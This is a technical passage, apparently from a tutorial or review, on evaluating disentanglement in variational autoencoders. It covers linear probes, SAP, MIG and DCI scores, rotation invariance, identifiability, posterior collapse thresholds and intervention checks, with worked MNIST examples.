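Every probe on z therefore has a counterpart on z′ that makes the same prediction for every image, and every probe w′ on z′ has a counterpart w = Aᵀw′ on z. Least squares minimizes the same error over the same set of possible predictions in both cases, so the fitted probes make the same predictions and have the same R² on both fitting and test images. The only exception is when some coordinate of the code is an exact linear function of the others on the fitting images. Several sets of weights then fit equally well, and their predictions for test images can differ.

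The earlier code that mixed slant and thickness is an example. It is the code with standardised thickness as z₁ and standardised slant as z₂, rotated by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Thickness equals (u₁ − u₂)/√2, so the full R² is still 1, but each single-coordinate R² is 0.5 (the correlations are 0.71 and −0.71). With ten independent coordinates, a rotation can spread thickness evenly, as (u₁ + … + u₁₀)/√10. The full R² is again 1, and each single-coordinate R² is 0.1.

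The proof assumes least squares without a penalty. Ridge regression also gives a rotated code the same score, because its penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, which rotation does not change (in the example, 1 before and 0.5 + 0.5 after). Standardising the coordinates after a rotation can stretch the code, which changes the penalty and makes the ridge score depend on the axes.

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which changes when the latent axes are rotated. The sum is 1 when thickness has its own coordinate, 1.41 when two coordinates share it equally and 3.16 when ten do. If the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.2 times this sum, it moves every weight in these examples towards zero by 0.2, and R² becomes 0.96, 0.92 and 0.60. A low lasso score can therefore be a sign that the code spreads a concept over several coordinates. But the score also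 falls when a concept's coordinate has little variance, and all three scores approach 1 as the penalty shrinks.

*Disentangling Latent Factors of Variational Auto-Encoder with Whitening* (2018) aims to make the axes of a trained VAE with ten latent coordinates more meaningful. The method finds the principal components of the VAE's codes for all the training images and uses the rescaled components as the new coordinates. The paper reports that the new code is more disentangled on faces and simple shapes. A least-squares probe would score the same on both codes, because an invertible linear map turns one into the other.

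Whitening helps only if the codes vary more in some directions than in others. In the 45-degree example, u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so every direction is equally good as a principal component and whitening cannot recover the thickness axis.

### Measures that do depend on the axes

The simplest measure is the list of single-coordinate R² values for each concept. The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) reduces this list to one number by comparing the best coordinate with the second best. For K concepts,

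SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (R²ₖ,best − R²ₖ,second).

The mutual information gap (MIG) makes the same comparison with mutual information, the amount of information that a coordinate carries about a concept:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ (Iₖ,best − Iₖ,second) / H(cₖ).

Dividing by the entropy H(cₖ) puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers usually sort a continuous concept into bins first, because this scale makes sense only for discrete values. Mutual information also captures nonlinear relations, so a coordinate that equals slant would get full credit for the distance from upright, although its R² for that concept is 0.

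DCI consists of three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Vafaii (2023), in *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling*, sets out the formulas. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of coordinate i to a regression that predicts concept j, for example the absolute value of its weight. Dividing Rᵢⱼ by the total for coordinate i gives Pᵢⱼ, and dividing it by the total for concept j gives Qᵢⱼ. With K concepts and d coordinates,

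- the disentanglement of coordinate i is Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,
- the completeness of concept j is Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_d Qᵢⱼ,
- informativeness is the accuracy of the regression, such as its R².

A coordinate's disentanglement is 1 if the coordinate matters to only one concept and 0 if it matters equally to all of them. A concept's completeness is 1 if a single coordinate predicts it and 0 if all coordinates contribute equally. The overall disentanglement score is an average over coordinates, and the overall completeness score is an average over concepts.

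Castro and colleagues used partial correlations to compare latent values with the Morpho-MNIST measurements. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after a regression has removed the linear influence of others from both. For thickness t and coordinate u₁, controlling for u₂, the formula is

r(t, u₁ | u₂) = (r(t, u₁) − r(t, u₂) r(u₁, u₂)) / √((1 − r(t, u₂)²)(1 − r(u₁, u₂)²)).

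In the rotated code this is 0.71/√0.5, or 1. Once u₂ is fixed, thickness depends only on u₁.

The table gives every measure for thickness in the three codes. In the two-coordinate codes, slant is the second concept.

| Measure | Own coordinate | Rotated by 45 degrees | Spread over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² on the whole code (informativeness) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best single-coordinate R² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
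| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 0 | Depends on the other concepts |
| Partial correlations, controlling for the other coordinates | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 | All 1 |

The 0 in the first code's partial correlations holds only if there is a little measurement error. Without any error, controlling for z₁ leaves no variation in thickness, so the correlation is undefined.

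A coordinate dedicated to thickness shows up as one large partial correlation in a row where the others are close to 0. An entry of 1 alone does not show that thickness has its own coordinate, because every coordinate in the last column has an entry of 1.

A coordinate and a concept can be related even when their entry is close to 0. The relation may be curved, or it may rise for some digits and fall for others. Controlling for the other coordinates can also bring the entry close to 0. Suppose two coordinates each equal thickness plus noise, with a noise variance of 0.001 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The second has an ordinary correlation of 0.89 with thickness, but its partial correlation is only 0.06, because the first already accounts for nearly everything the second could predict about thickness.

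SAP, MIG and completeness measure whether a concept is encoded in a single coordinate, while disentanglement measures whether a coordinate encodes a single concept. The results can differ. For example, if one coordinate contains the sum of thickness and slant and the other is noise, completeness is 1 for both concepts, but the disentanglement of the first coordinate is 0.

Completeness also depends on the size of the code. If two coordinates share thickness equally, completeness is 0 in a code with two coordinates, 0.70 with ten and 0.89 with 420. SAP is 0 in all three cases.

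DCI scores depend just as much on how importance is defined, so a published score is hard to interpret without that definition. Vafaii first tried the lasso and found that the scores depended strongly on its penalty. He switched to ordinary regression and measured importance by shuffling one coordinate's values among the images and recording how much accuracy fell. In the two-coordinate example, a rotation of 20 degrees gives weights of 0.94 and 0.34. Completeness is then 0.16 if importance is the absolute weight, and 0.48 if it is the drop in accuracy from shuffling, which grows with the square of the weight.

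Locatello and colleagues compared how six such measures ranked their trained models. On dSprites and two of its variants, the rankings agreed strongly, except those from modularity, which uses mutual information to check whether each coordinate depends on at most one concept. On the other datasets, the rankings agreed only mildly. It is therefore safer to base a claim that a code has meaningful axes on two measures, preferably one that scores concepts and one that scores coordinates.

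A researcher can also look for a direction instead of an axis. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) selects images that share one value of a concept, encodes them, and finds the direction in which their codes vary least. It repeats this for other values and combines the results. In the rotated code, digits of equal thickness differ only along the slant direction, so the method would recover thickness as the direction of u₁ − u₂. Like the probe, this method tests for a consistent linear direction, which need not align with any axis.

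### Whether images alone can determine the axes

If an axis in one trained VAE matches a concept on these measures, the match may be an accident of that training run. Locatello and colleagues prove that images alone cannot determine what the axes should represent.

Their theorem applies to any prior that has a density and at least two coordinates, all independent. For such a prior, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and, for almost every z, changing any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z).

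Suppose a decoder draws digits from z, with thickness in the first coordinate and slant in the second. A second decoder could receive f(z), undo f and draw the same digits. A code that is perfectly disentangled for one model is completely entangled for the other, but both models produce the same distribution of images, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them.

For the standard normal prior, the 45-degree rotation is such a map. The theorem does not require rotation to preserve the prior. If each coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each one to a standard normal value, rotate, and convert back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), then (0.76, 0.76). The new coordinates are again uniform, and each depends on both old ones.

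Maps that preserve the prior can also greatly reduce linear readability. For example, we can take the code with thickness in z₁ and rotate each point around the origin by r²/2 radians, where r is its distance from the origin, so that points further out turn more. This twist leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged but lowers the full R² for thickness from 1 to 0.25. The images and the prior therefore don't guarantee a high R² either.

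Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentangling requires an inductive bias, meaning a preference built into the method for some solutions over others, and that this bias has to suit the data. They do not conclude that disentangling is impossible in practice. Their proof covers priors with independent coordinates, though they expect a similar result for other priors.

### How the encoder's noise favours some directions

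Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius identify one such bias in the ordinary VAE in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. They first prove that, with a standard normal prior, rotating the encoder's distribution and undoing the rotation in the decoder does not change the training objective. They use a code for faces to show how such a rotation can make the coordinates harder to interpret. One rotation turns a coordinate for the direction of the face into a mix of 0.75 direction, 0.25 skin brightness and 0.61 hair length, and reconstruction is as good as before.

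A real encoder cannot reproduce every rotation of the latent space, because its noise is always independent along the axes. Rotating a Gaussian with unequal standard deviations makes the noise in its coordinates correlated, which the encoder cannot produce. The choice of axes therefore affects the objective.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a linear decoder with Gaussian pixel noise of variance s². Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, a matrix whose column j gives the change in each pixel per unit change in coordinate j. The ideal noise for the code has the inverse covariance

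Λ = I + JᵀJ/s².

The best that independent noise can do is to give coordinate j a variance of 1/Λⱼⱼ. Compared with the ideal, this costs

½ (Σⱼ ln Λⱼⱼ − ln det Λ) nats per image.

The penalty is zero only if Λ is diagonal. The columns of J are then orthogonal, so different latent coordinates change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

Suppose thickness and slant each have their own coordinate and Λ has 100 and 10 on its diagonal. The encoder then transmits thickness with a standard deviation of 0.10 and slant with 0.32, with no extra loss. After a 45-degree rotation, both diagonal entries are 55 and the loss rises by 0.55 nats per image, so the training objective favors the unrotated code.

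This preference depends on the two concepts affecting the image by different amounts. If the entries are 100 and 80, the penalty for the rotation falls to 0.006 nats. If both are 100, the penalty is zero and the noise favours no direction.

The favoured directions may also differ from the concepts. Making a digit larger and making its stroke thicker both add ink around the outer edge. Suppose the two pixel changes are equally strong and have a cosine of 0.5 (orthogonal changes would have 0). A code with one coordinate for size and one for thickness then adds about 0.14 nats per image to the loss, while a code made of their sum and difference adds nothing. The noise therefore pushes the VAE away from the code a person would want and towards the sum-and-difference code, in which each single-coordinate R² is 0.5.

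Rolínek and colleagues prove that a version of this preference holds for nonlinear decoders. They assume a squared reconstruction error and the polarized regime, in which every coordinate is either precise or pure noise, and they replace the decoder with a linear approximation around each image. They hold the total KL penalty and the reconstruction from mean codes fixed, vary only the local orientation of the code and the amount of noise, and find that J has orthogonal columns at the optimum. The result covers only part of the objective, whereas in real training the orientation has to emerge together with everything else.

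In *Disentangling Disentanglement*, a summary of a 2024 paper, Allen tries to derive statistical independence from orthogonality. Moving along one latent axis traces a curve through image space, and if the columns of J are orthogonal everywhere, the curves for different axes cross at right angles. Allen argues that the probability distribution over the decoder's outputs then splits into independent components, one for each latent coordinate. If the real images also consist of independent components, the model fits them best when its components match theirs, so each coordinate ends up corresponding to one component of the real images.

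The argument requires that the images come from independent factors, that the decoder is smooth and gives different outputs for different codes, and that its second derivatives are small almost everywhere. The components must also be distinguishable from each other, which Allen compares to the need for distinct singular values in the linear case. The two equal entries of 100 in the example above violate this condition.

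Allen also notes that independent noise pushes the VAE towards solutions with orthogonal columns where they exist, but does not force the columns to be orthogonal. He leaves open why, if the objective favours disentangled codes, Locatello and colleagues did not find them more reliably.

The theorem and the noise argument are compatible because the theorem concerns what the distribution of images determines without further assumptions, and independent noise is a further assumption. That assumption makes the axes of a VAE less arbitrary than the prior suggests, but it favours directions with orthogonal and unequal effects on pixels. Whether those directions match slant or thickness depends on the dataset. The random seed also had a large influence in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues, which is another reason to measure the axes in every trained model.

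### Trained models with high scores

*Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* (Vafaii, Yates and Butts, 2023) reports both kinds of score. The inputs are simulated optic flow, the pattern of motion that reaches the eye of a moving observer. Each input is a 17-by-17 grid of arrows. Eleven known quantities determine it: two for the point at which the observer looks, three for the observer's velocity, and six for the position and velocity of a moving object.

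Their model, the cNVAE, has 420 coordinates in 21 groups. It learns a prior in which each group after the first depends on the groups before it. The coordinates are therefore not independent in the prior, and the symmetry argument for the standard normal does not apply directly. For comparison, they trained an ordinary VAE with 420 coordinates and about as many weights as the cNVAE.

Linear regressions from the whole code to each quantity gave an average R² of 0.898 for the cNVAE and 0.548 for the ordinary VAE, each with the β that maximised this score. The average was 0.235 for the raw input and 0.236 for 420 principal components, so both models made the quantities much easier to read than they were in the raw input.

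Vafaii then searched for the coordinate most strongly correlated with each quantity. The table gives the results for the observer's point of gaze, with the squared correlations added.

| Quantity | cNVAE: best correlation | cNVAE: single-coordinate R² | Ordinary VAE: best correlation | Ordinary VAE: single-coordinate R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal gaze position | −0.91 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
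| Vertical gaze position | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Regression on all of the cNVAE's latent coordinates recovered the point of gaze almost perfectly, and a single coordinate for each direction accounted for most of that accuracy. The ordinary VAE did not capture the moving object. It did represent gaze and the observer's own motion, but it spread them over many coordinates, which is why its completeness scores were low. Choosing the best of 420 coordinates can inflate a correlation by chance, but with 75,000 test samples an unrelated coordinate would rarely reach a correlation above 0.02.

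A second experiment with the same models shows a clearer difference between the two kinds of score. Vafaii and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the activity of 141 neurons in MT, a motion area of the monkey brain, from the models' codes. The correlations between predicted and recorded activity were similar, reaching at most 0.517 for the cNVAE and 0.509 for the ordinary VAE. They then computed an alignment score for each neuron with the same formula as completeness. The cNVAE's average alignment score was higher at all 16 values of β, and significantly so at 15 of them. The differences in prediction were smaller, and sometimes favored one model and sometimes the other.

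The axis scores depend on how the researcher describes the concepts. Vafaii noticed a coordinate that seemed to mix all three components of the observer's velocity and had a disentanglement of about 0.38. With eleven concepts, a coordinate that is equally useful for predicting four or five of them would get this score. When he described the velocity by speed and direction instead, the same coordinate scored about 0.81, because it encoded speed alone. Similarly, a digit coordinate that seems to mix width and height might encode their ratio.

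The evidence for digits is less complete. In *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, Pastrana (2022) trained VAEs with ten latent coordinates on MNIST, then moved one coordinate at a time from −5 to 5 and inspected the decoded digits by eye. An ordinary VAE showed no clear pattern. A β-VAE with β = 10 left some coordinates unused, but moving one of the others turned an 8 into a 6 at one end of the range and a 3 at the other.

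The pattern became clear when Pastrana also gave the encoder and decoder the digit's label. Three coordinates then appeared to control line weight, tilt and width, and kept those roles across digits. The other seven had no visible effect. This is probably because the code no longer had to carry the digit's identity, which left its limited capacity for style.

Visual inspection can miss a moderate mixture of properties. A coordinate rotated by 20 degrees from thickness towards slant still has an R² of 0.88 for thickness, and its effect on slant may be hard to see in a row of small images. The range also matters. Fewer than one in a million values from a standard normal lie beyond 5 in either direction, so much of such a row shows the decoder's response to codes it almost never received in training. Measuring the three properties with Morpho-MNIST and computing single-coordinate R² values would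 test Pastrana's labels directly.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, do use a regression, but it runs from the image to the code. They call their model bfVAE because it combines β-VAE with FactorVAE, a VAE that penalises dependence between coordinates. For each coordinate k, their sparse regression predicts the mean μₖ from the input features X, which are the pixels in the case of MNIST. It splits the weights into two parts, D and B, and minimises

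(1/2n) Σₖ ‖μₖ − X(Dₖ + Bₖ)‖² + λ_D Σₖⱼ |Dₖⱼ| + λ_B Σⱼ maxₖ |Bₖⱼ|.

The penalty on D counts every weight separately. The penalty on B counts only the largest weight for each pixel, so using the same pixel for several coordinates adds no further penalty. The weights that remain in D therefore indicate pixels that are particularly connected to one coordinate. Rotating the code would change these weights, so the regression is sensitive to the axes. But it requires no measured concepts, so a good fit would not be evidence that the code encodes thickness or slant.

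Lang and colleagues also measured how changing one coordinate affects each pixel of the decoded image, and summarised the overlap between coordinates in a separation index from 0 to 1. The index reaches 1 when each active coordinate affects its own set of pixels. On MNIST, bfVAE scored 0.184 and five other VAEs scored 0.053 to 0.095, based on ten training runs each. Training does not fix the order of the coordinates, so coordinate 3 in one run may correspond to coordinate 8 in another. Lang and colleagues therefore matched the coordinates between runs before averaging, and the same matching is needed before averaging single-coordinate R² values.

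A low index on MNIST is hard to interpret because thickness and slant both change pixels along the edges of the stroke, so even a code with a perfect coordinate for each would have heavy overlap. The index also sometimes disagrees with measures that use known factors. On a synthetic table with four factors, the DIP-VAE-I variant had a higher index than the ordinary VAE (0.633 against 0.544) but a lower Higgins et al. disentanglement score (0.84 against 0.96).

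Even bfVAE, which had the highest index on MNIST, did not encode each concept on its own axis. Lang and colleagues describe several of its seven active coordinates as transitions between digits, such as from 2 to 3 or from 0 to 1. Along one coordinate, a slanted 1 becomes a 3 while the slant also changes. A probe on the whole code might still predict slant well, even though that coordinate carries information about both slant and digit identity.

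## What a low score can mean

A low R² on the whole code means no weighted sum of the coordinates predicts the measured concept well on those images. The VAE may still encode the concept nonlinearly. The images may also vary too little in the concept, or the measurements may be too noisy, for any probe to score well. If none of these explains the score, the encoder has probably discarded the concept.

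### Curved encodings

If z₁ follows a standard normal distribution and the concept equals z₁², the code determines the concept exactly, but a linear probe's R² is 0, as in the earlier example of a digit's distance from upright.

A nonlinear relationship lowers the score less if it always increases. If the concept equals exp(a·z₁), the linear probe has an R² of a²/(exp(a²) − 1), which is 0.88 for a = 0.5 and 0.58 for a = 1. Probing the logarithm of the concept would give an R² of 1 in both cases. The researcher should choose such a transformation using the tuning set.

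Angles are harder because they return to their starting point after a full turn. Rotating a shape from 359 to 360 degrees hardly changes the image, but a single coordinate that followed the angle would have to jump from one end of its range to the other. Leeb and colleagues point out that a model could avoid the jump by embedding a periodic quantity in two coordinates, such as its sine and cosine.

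Let the angle θ be spread evenly from −π to π, and let the code contain sin θ and cos θ. The covariance of θ with sin θ is 1, the variance of sin θ is ½, the variance of θ is π²/3, and cos θ does not help. The probe therefore scores

R² = 1²/(½ · π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The largest errors occur near ±180 degrees, where two almost identical images have measured angles almost 360 degrees apart. Fitting one probe to sin θ and another to cos θ removes the problem, and both score 1. Symmetric shapes need a multiple of the angle, so the targets are sin 2θ and cos 2θ for an ellipse, and sin 4θ and cos 4θ for a square. dSprites therefore needs a separate rotation probe for each shape.

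Handwriting slant is hardly affected, because it covers a small part of the circle. For angles spread evenly between −30 and 30 degrees, the same calculation gives an R² above 0.999.

### Why a stronger probe tests a weaker claim

A researcher who does not know the shape of the curve can compare the linear probe with a small nonlinear one. A simple way to build one is to add the squares and pairwise products of the coordinates to the regression. With ten coordinates, this raises the number of fitted values from 11 to 66. The score for z₁² rises from 0 to 1, and the score for the absolute value of z₁ rises from 0 to 0.88. The score for the angle stored as sine and cosine rises only from 0.61 to 0.76, because a smooth curve cannot reproduce the jump at 180 degrees.

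If the nonlinear probe scores much higher than the linear one, the code contains the concept in a nonlinear form. This is a weaker claim than linear readability because many more codes would satisfy it. A probe of unlimited power could recover every Morpho-MNIST measurement from any code that gives different images different values, because the measurements are functions of the image. Such a probe would test whether the code retains the information, but not how that information is organised. It helps to fix the nonlinear probe's size in advance, report its score next to the linear one, and fit the same probe to the principal components.

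In *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations*, Litany, Morcos and colleagues (2020) used only linear maps for a similar reason, but while training an autoencoder. They used images with known factors and learned one matrix per factor. Multiplying a code by the scale matrix, for example, had to give a code that decodes to the same shape at a fixed scale. They argue that if the maps could be nonlinear, training would put little pressure on the encoder to learn a code that is easy to manipulate, and even less if the maps were more powerful. On dSprites, the matrices worked one at a time and three in a row, although training had combined at most two. An ordinary VAE's objective has no term that rewards this linear structure, so a curved encoding does not mean that its training failed.

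### Directions that differ between digits

A code can also represent a concept linearly within each digit but use a different direction for each digit. Thickening a 1 adds ink on both sides of a single line, while thickening an 8 also shrinks its two holes. The training objective does not require one direction of the code to produce both changes. A direction that thickens a 1 could instead widen the loops of an 8.

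Suppose that a dataset contains equally many 1s and 8s, that the coordinates are independent and standard normal within each digit, and that standardised thickness is an exact linear function of the code for each digit. If the two thickness directions differ by an angle φ, a single probe for both digits scores

R² = cos²(φ/2).

A single probe shared by two digits would score 0.75 if their directions were 60 degrees apart, 0.5 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. With ten digits and ten directions at right angles to each other, it would score only 0.1. Separate probes for each digit would score 1 in every case.

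Three regressions on a code with ten coordinates show where the pooled probe fails:

1. One set of weights and one constant for all digits (11 fitted numbers).
2. One set of weights, with a separate constant for each digit (20 fitted numbers).
3. Separate weights and a separate constant for each digit (110 fitted numbers).

The researcher should again score all three regressions against the variance within digits. If the second scores higher than the first, the digits occupy different positions along a shared direction. If the third scores higher than the second, the direction differs from digit to digit. With 6,000 fitting images, each digit has about 600, so overfitting raises the third regression's squared error on new images by only about 2%.

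Another check is to apply the probe for 1s to the 8s and compute the squared correlation. In the example above, it is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

A linear probe can score low because the concept has a different direction for each digit or because its encoding is curved. A nonlinear probe alone cannot distinguish these cases. It can score well in both, since it may identify the digit from the code and then use that digit's direction. Linear probes trained separately on each digit score well only if the encoding is linear within each digit.

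In Pastrana's MNIST experiment, coordinates kept the same roles across digits only when the model also received the digit label. This hints that, in practice, the direction that encodes a concept can differ from digit to digit.

### Concepts with a narrow range

Prediction errors, like measurement errors, lower R² more when the range is narrow. If the typical error for thickness is 0.3 pixels and the standard deviation of thickness is 0.8 pixels, R² is 1 − 0.09/0.64, or 0.86. Among digits with a standard deviation of 0.4 pixels, the same error gives 1 − 0.09/0.16, or 0.44.

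Height in MNIST, for example, varies little. Castro and colleagues explain that the dataset's makers scaled the digits to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so all have about the same height except a minority that were wider than they were tall.

A few unusually wide digits can largely determine a probe's score for height. Suppose that 95% of the digits are around 20 pixels high and the other 5%, the wide ones, are around 16, with a standard deviation of 0.3 pixels in each group. A probe that only distinguishes the wide digits from the rest then has an R² of 0.89 for height. If the test set had no wide digits, the same probe would score about 0.

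The scaling also removed the digit's original size, since large and small handwriting now fill the same box. Castro and colleagues mention that the different scaling factors contributed to the variation in stroke thickness, so the images may hold a trace of the original size. But a low score for original size would still mainly be due to the dataset.

A researcher can detect a range effect by reporting the typical error in pixels next to the concept's standard deviation. If two sets of digits have similar errors but different R² values, the difference comes from the range. A convolutional network trained to predict the concept directly from the image gives a rough idea of how small the error could be.

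The VAE can also drop a concept because the concept's range is narrow. Halving a concept's standard deviation cuts the pixel variance it causes to about a quarter, which makes the concept less worth encoding.

### Concepts lost to compression

If a coordinate improves the reconstruction term by less than it adds to the KL penalty, training turns it into noise. Researchers call this posterior collapse, because the encoder's distribution for that coordinate (the posterior) becomes the same as the prior. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies when this happens in a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) extends the analysis to other values of β.

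Take one direction in the space of images. Let x be an image's deviation from the average along this direction, with variance λ, and let a single coordinate encode it. The encoder produces z = vx plus noise of variance τ². The decoder predicts wz and assumes pixel noise with a fixed variance s². Training then minimises

(1/2s²)[(1 − wv)²λ + w²τ²] + (β/2)[v²λ + τ² − 1 − ln τ²].

The first bracket is the average squared error of the reconstruction, and the rest is the weighted KL penalty. Three steps give the solution.

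1. For a fixed decoder weight w, setting the derivatives with respect to v and τ² to zero gives v = w/(w² + βs²) and τ² = βs²/(w² + βs²).
2. Substituting these and writing u for w² + βs² leaves (β/2)(λ/u + ln u), plus a constant.
3. This expression is lowest at u = λ, which means w² = λ − βs². But w² cannot be negative, so if βs² is at least λ, the best choice is w = 0.

A coordinate therefore survives only if λ > βs². With a data variance of 5 and a decoder noise variance of 1, it survives at β = 4 but not at β = 6. The table also gives the probe's R² when the concept is x itself.

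| β | w² | Encoder noise τ² | Variance of the mean code | KL (nats) | R² on mean codes | R² on sampled codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score on mean codes stays at 1 until the coordinate disappears, while the score on sampled codes falls steadily as 1 − βs²/λ. A large gap between the two can therefore mean that a concept is close to being lost.

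When the code has several coordinates, each active coordinate aligns with one principal component of the images, provided that the components have different variances. Each coordinate switches off at its own threshold of β. For MNIST with s² = 1, Wang and Ziyin give the first five thresholds as 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57. If a concept's squared correlations are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.09 with the first three components and zero with the rest, the R² on mean codes drops from 0.74 to 0.65 as β passes 3.25, to 0.49 as it passes 3.74, and to 0 as it passes 5.12.

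Only the product βs² matters for the threshold, so β can't be interpreted without the noise variance s². An easy programming mistake is to average the squared error over 784 pixels but add the full KL divergence. This has the same effect as setting β to 1 and s² to 392. Since 392 is far above 5.12, a linear VAE trained on MNIST with this loss would encode nothing.

The most direct check for compression is to measure the concept on the reconstructions. In the linear VAE, decoding the mean code gives (1 − βs²/λ)x. If x is thickness, a digit 1 pixel thicker than average is reconstructed as only 0.2 pixels thicker at β = 4, and with average thickness at β = 6. The slope of a regression from original to reconstructed values is better to report than the correlation, which is still 1 at β = 4. The regression should be run separately for each digit class, because a decoder that draws every 8 with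 a typical thickness for 8s would otherwise seem to preserve some information about thickness. Blur can distort the measurement, so a slope slightly below 1 is weak evidence of a loss.

If the reconstructions preserve the concept but the linear probe fails, the code must represent the concept along a curve or in a way that differs between digits. If the reconstructions lose the concept, retraining with a smaller β shows whether the KL penalty caused the loss.

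### Collapse in nonlinear VAEs

Lucas and colleagues also trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 coordinates on MNIST. They counted a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. With the decoder's noise variance fixed at 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the share of collapsed coordinates was 90%, 27%, 3% and 0%. The pattern was less regular on CelebA, where the share rose from 3% at a variance of 1 to 33% at 0.1.

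When the MNIST models learned the noise variance, the results still depended on its starting value. Models that started at 10 ended at 1.32 with 74% of their coordinates collapsed, while models that started at 0.01 ended at 1.19 with 23% collapsed. Lucas and colleagues suggest that training can get stuck in a local optimum. A concept may be missing because of how training began, so retraining with a lower starting variance is worthwhile before concluding that the model cannot encode it.

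The predicted thresholds are fairly accurate for total collapse. Wang and Ziyin's nonlinear VAE on MNIST collapsed at a β of about 5, close to the predicted 5.12. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a convolutional β-VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The theory predicted total collapse at 22.15, and the KL divergence reached zero near that value. In their other experiments, the coordinates seemed to collapse one after another.

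The boundary is only approximate, though. The theory predicts a KL divergence of 0 when the noise variance is twice the largest data variance, but *Spherical VAE with Cluster-Aware Feasible Regions* (2026) reports 0.28 for an ordinary VAE on MNIST. The divergence was 0.00 when the noise variance was five times the largest data variance.

Collapse can be widespread even without a raised β. In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025), only 13% of the coordinates were active on Fashion-MNIST at β = 1, and the share rose as β fell. Switching off coordinates is more likely to remove a factor when the VAE has fewer to spare. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared VAEs with ten coordinates and found that a β-VAE did better than an ordinary VAE on datasets with five or six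 factors, but worse on those with seven to ten.

Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) prove in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* that a linear β-VAE loses all information about the factors for any β above 1. This is consistent with the example in which a coordinate survives β = 4, because their decoder learns its noise variance s² instead of keeping it fixed. In the linear VAE, the average squared error along an active direction is βs². If β is above 1, a decoder that sets s² equal to its error therefore keeps raising s² until βs² exceeds λ and the direction is no longer active.

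Vu and colleagues also show that SAP and MIG fall to 0 in this case. R² on the whole code must therefore be high before a low SAP score counts as evidence that a concept is spread over several coordinates. If both are low, the code may contain nothing to disentangle.

The newest of these experiments are in *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026). Demisse argues that as a coordinate's noise approaches the prior's, the reconstruction signal can weaken faster than the pull of the KL term, so a weak coordinate drifts into total collapse while strong ones stay active. The proposed remedy is to raise the standard deviation σ to a power above 1 when drawing the code, which gives the decoder less noise than the KL term assumes. On black-and-white MNIST, this reduced collapsed coordinates from 16 to 1 and improved reconstruction.

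A collapsed coordinate does not always mean a lost concept. Demisse notes that some collapse is natural in a large code, because parts of the image, such as the corners in MNIST, carry no information. A good likelihood is not evidence that the code kept a concept either. In a test with a PixelCNN decoder, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, two models had nearly the same likelihood (3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension), but one used 6.2 times as much of its decoder's capacity for the code as the other.

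### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can lower the same score, so one positive check does not rule out the others.

| Cause | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Curved encoding | A small nonlinear probe scores much higher than a linear one, even within a single digit | Probe a transformed concept, such as its logarithm or its sine and cosine |
| Directions that differ between digits | Separate linear probes score much higher than a pooled one | Apply one digit's probe to another digit |
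| Narrow range | R² is low although the error in pixels is small | Compare the error with the concept's standard deviation |
| Noisy measurements | Repeated measurements of the same digit disagree | Compute the correlation between the repeats |
| Weak encoding, close to collapse | R² is high on mean codes but low on sampled codes | Regress the concept in reconstructions on the original values and look for a slope well below 1 |
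| Loss by compression | Linear, nonlinear and separate probes all score low, and reconstructions show only average values | Retrain with a smaller β or a lower decoder noise variance |

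## Checking the probe on decoded images and with people

A probe's score does not depend on the decoder. To test whether the decoder uses a concept, the researcher has to intervene by changing the code, decoding it and measuring the resulting image.

### Moving the code and measuring the result

If a linear probe for thickness has weights w, adding Δ·w/‖w‖² to a code raises the predicted thickness by exactly Δ, because the step changes the weighted sum by Δ·(wᵀw)/‖w‖² = Δ.

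1. Encode a held-out digit, decode its mean code, and measure thickness, slant, width and the other concepts on this reconstruction.
2. Add the step to the mean code, for example with Δ = 0.8 pixels.
3. Decode the new code and measure the same concepts again.
4. Divide the measured change in thickness by 0.8, and the change in every other concept by that concept's standard deviation.
5. Repeat this for many digits, in both directions and with several step sizes, and report the averages. Steps of the same length in random directions provide a baseline.

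The starting point is the reconstruction, not the original digit, because any blur from the decoder would otherwise count as part of the change.

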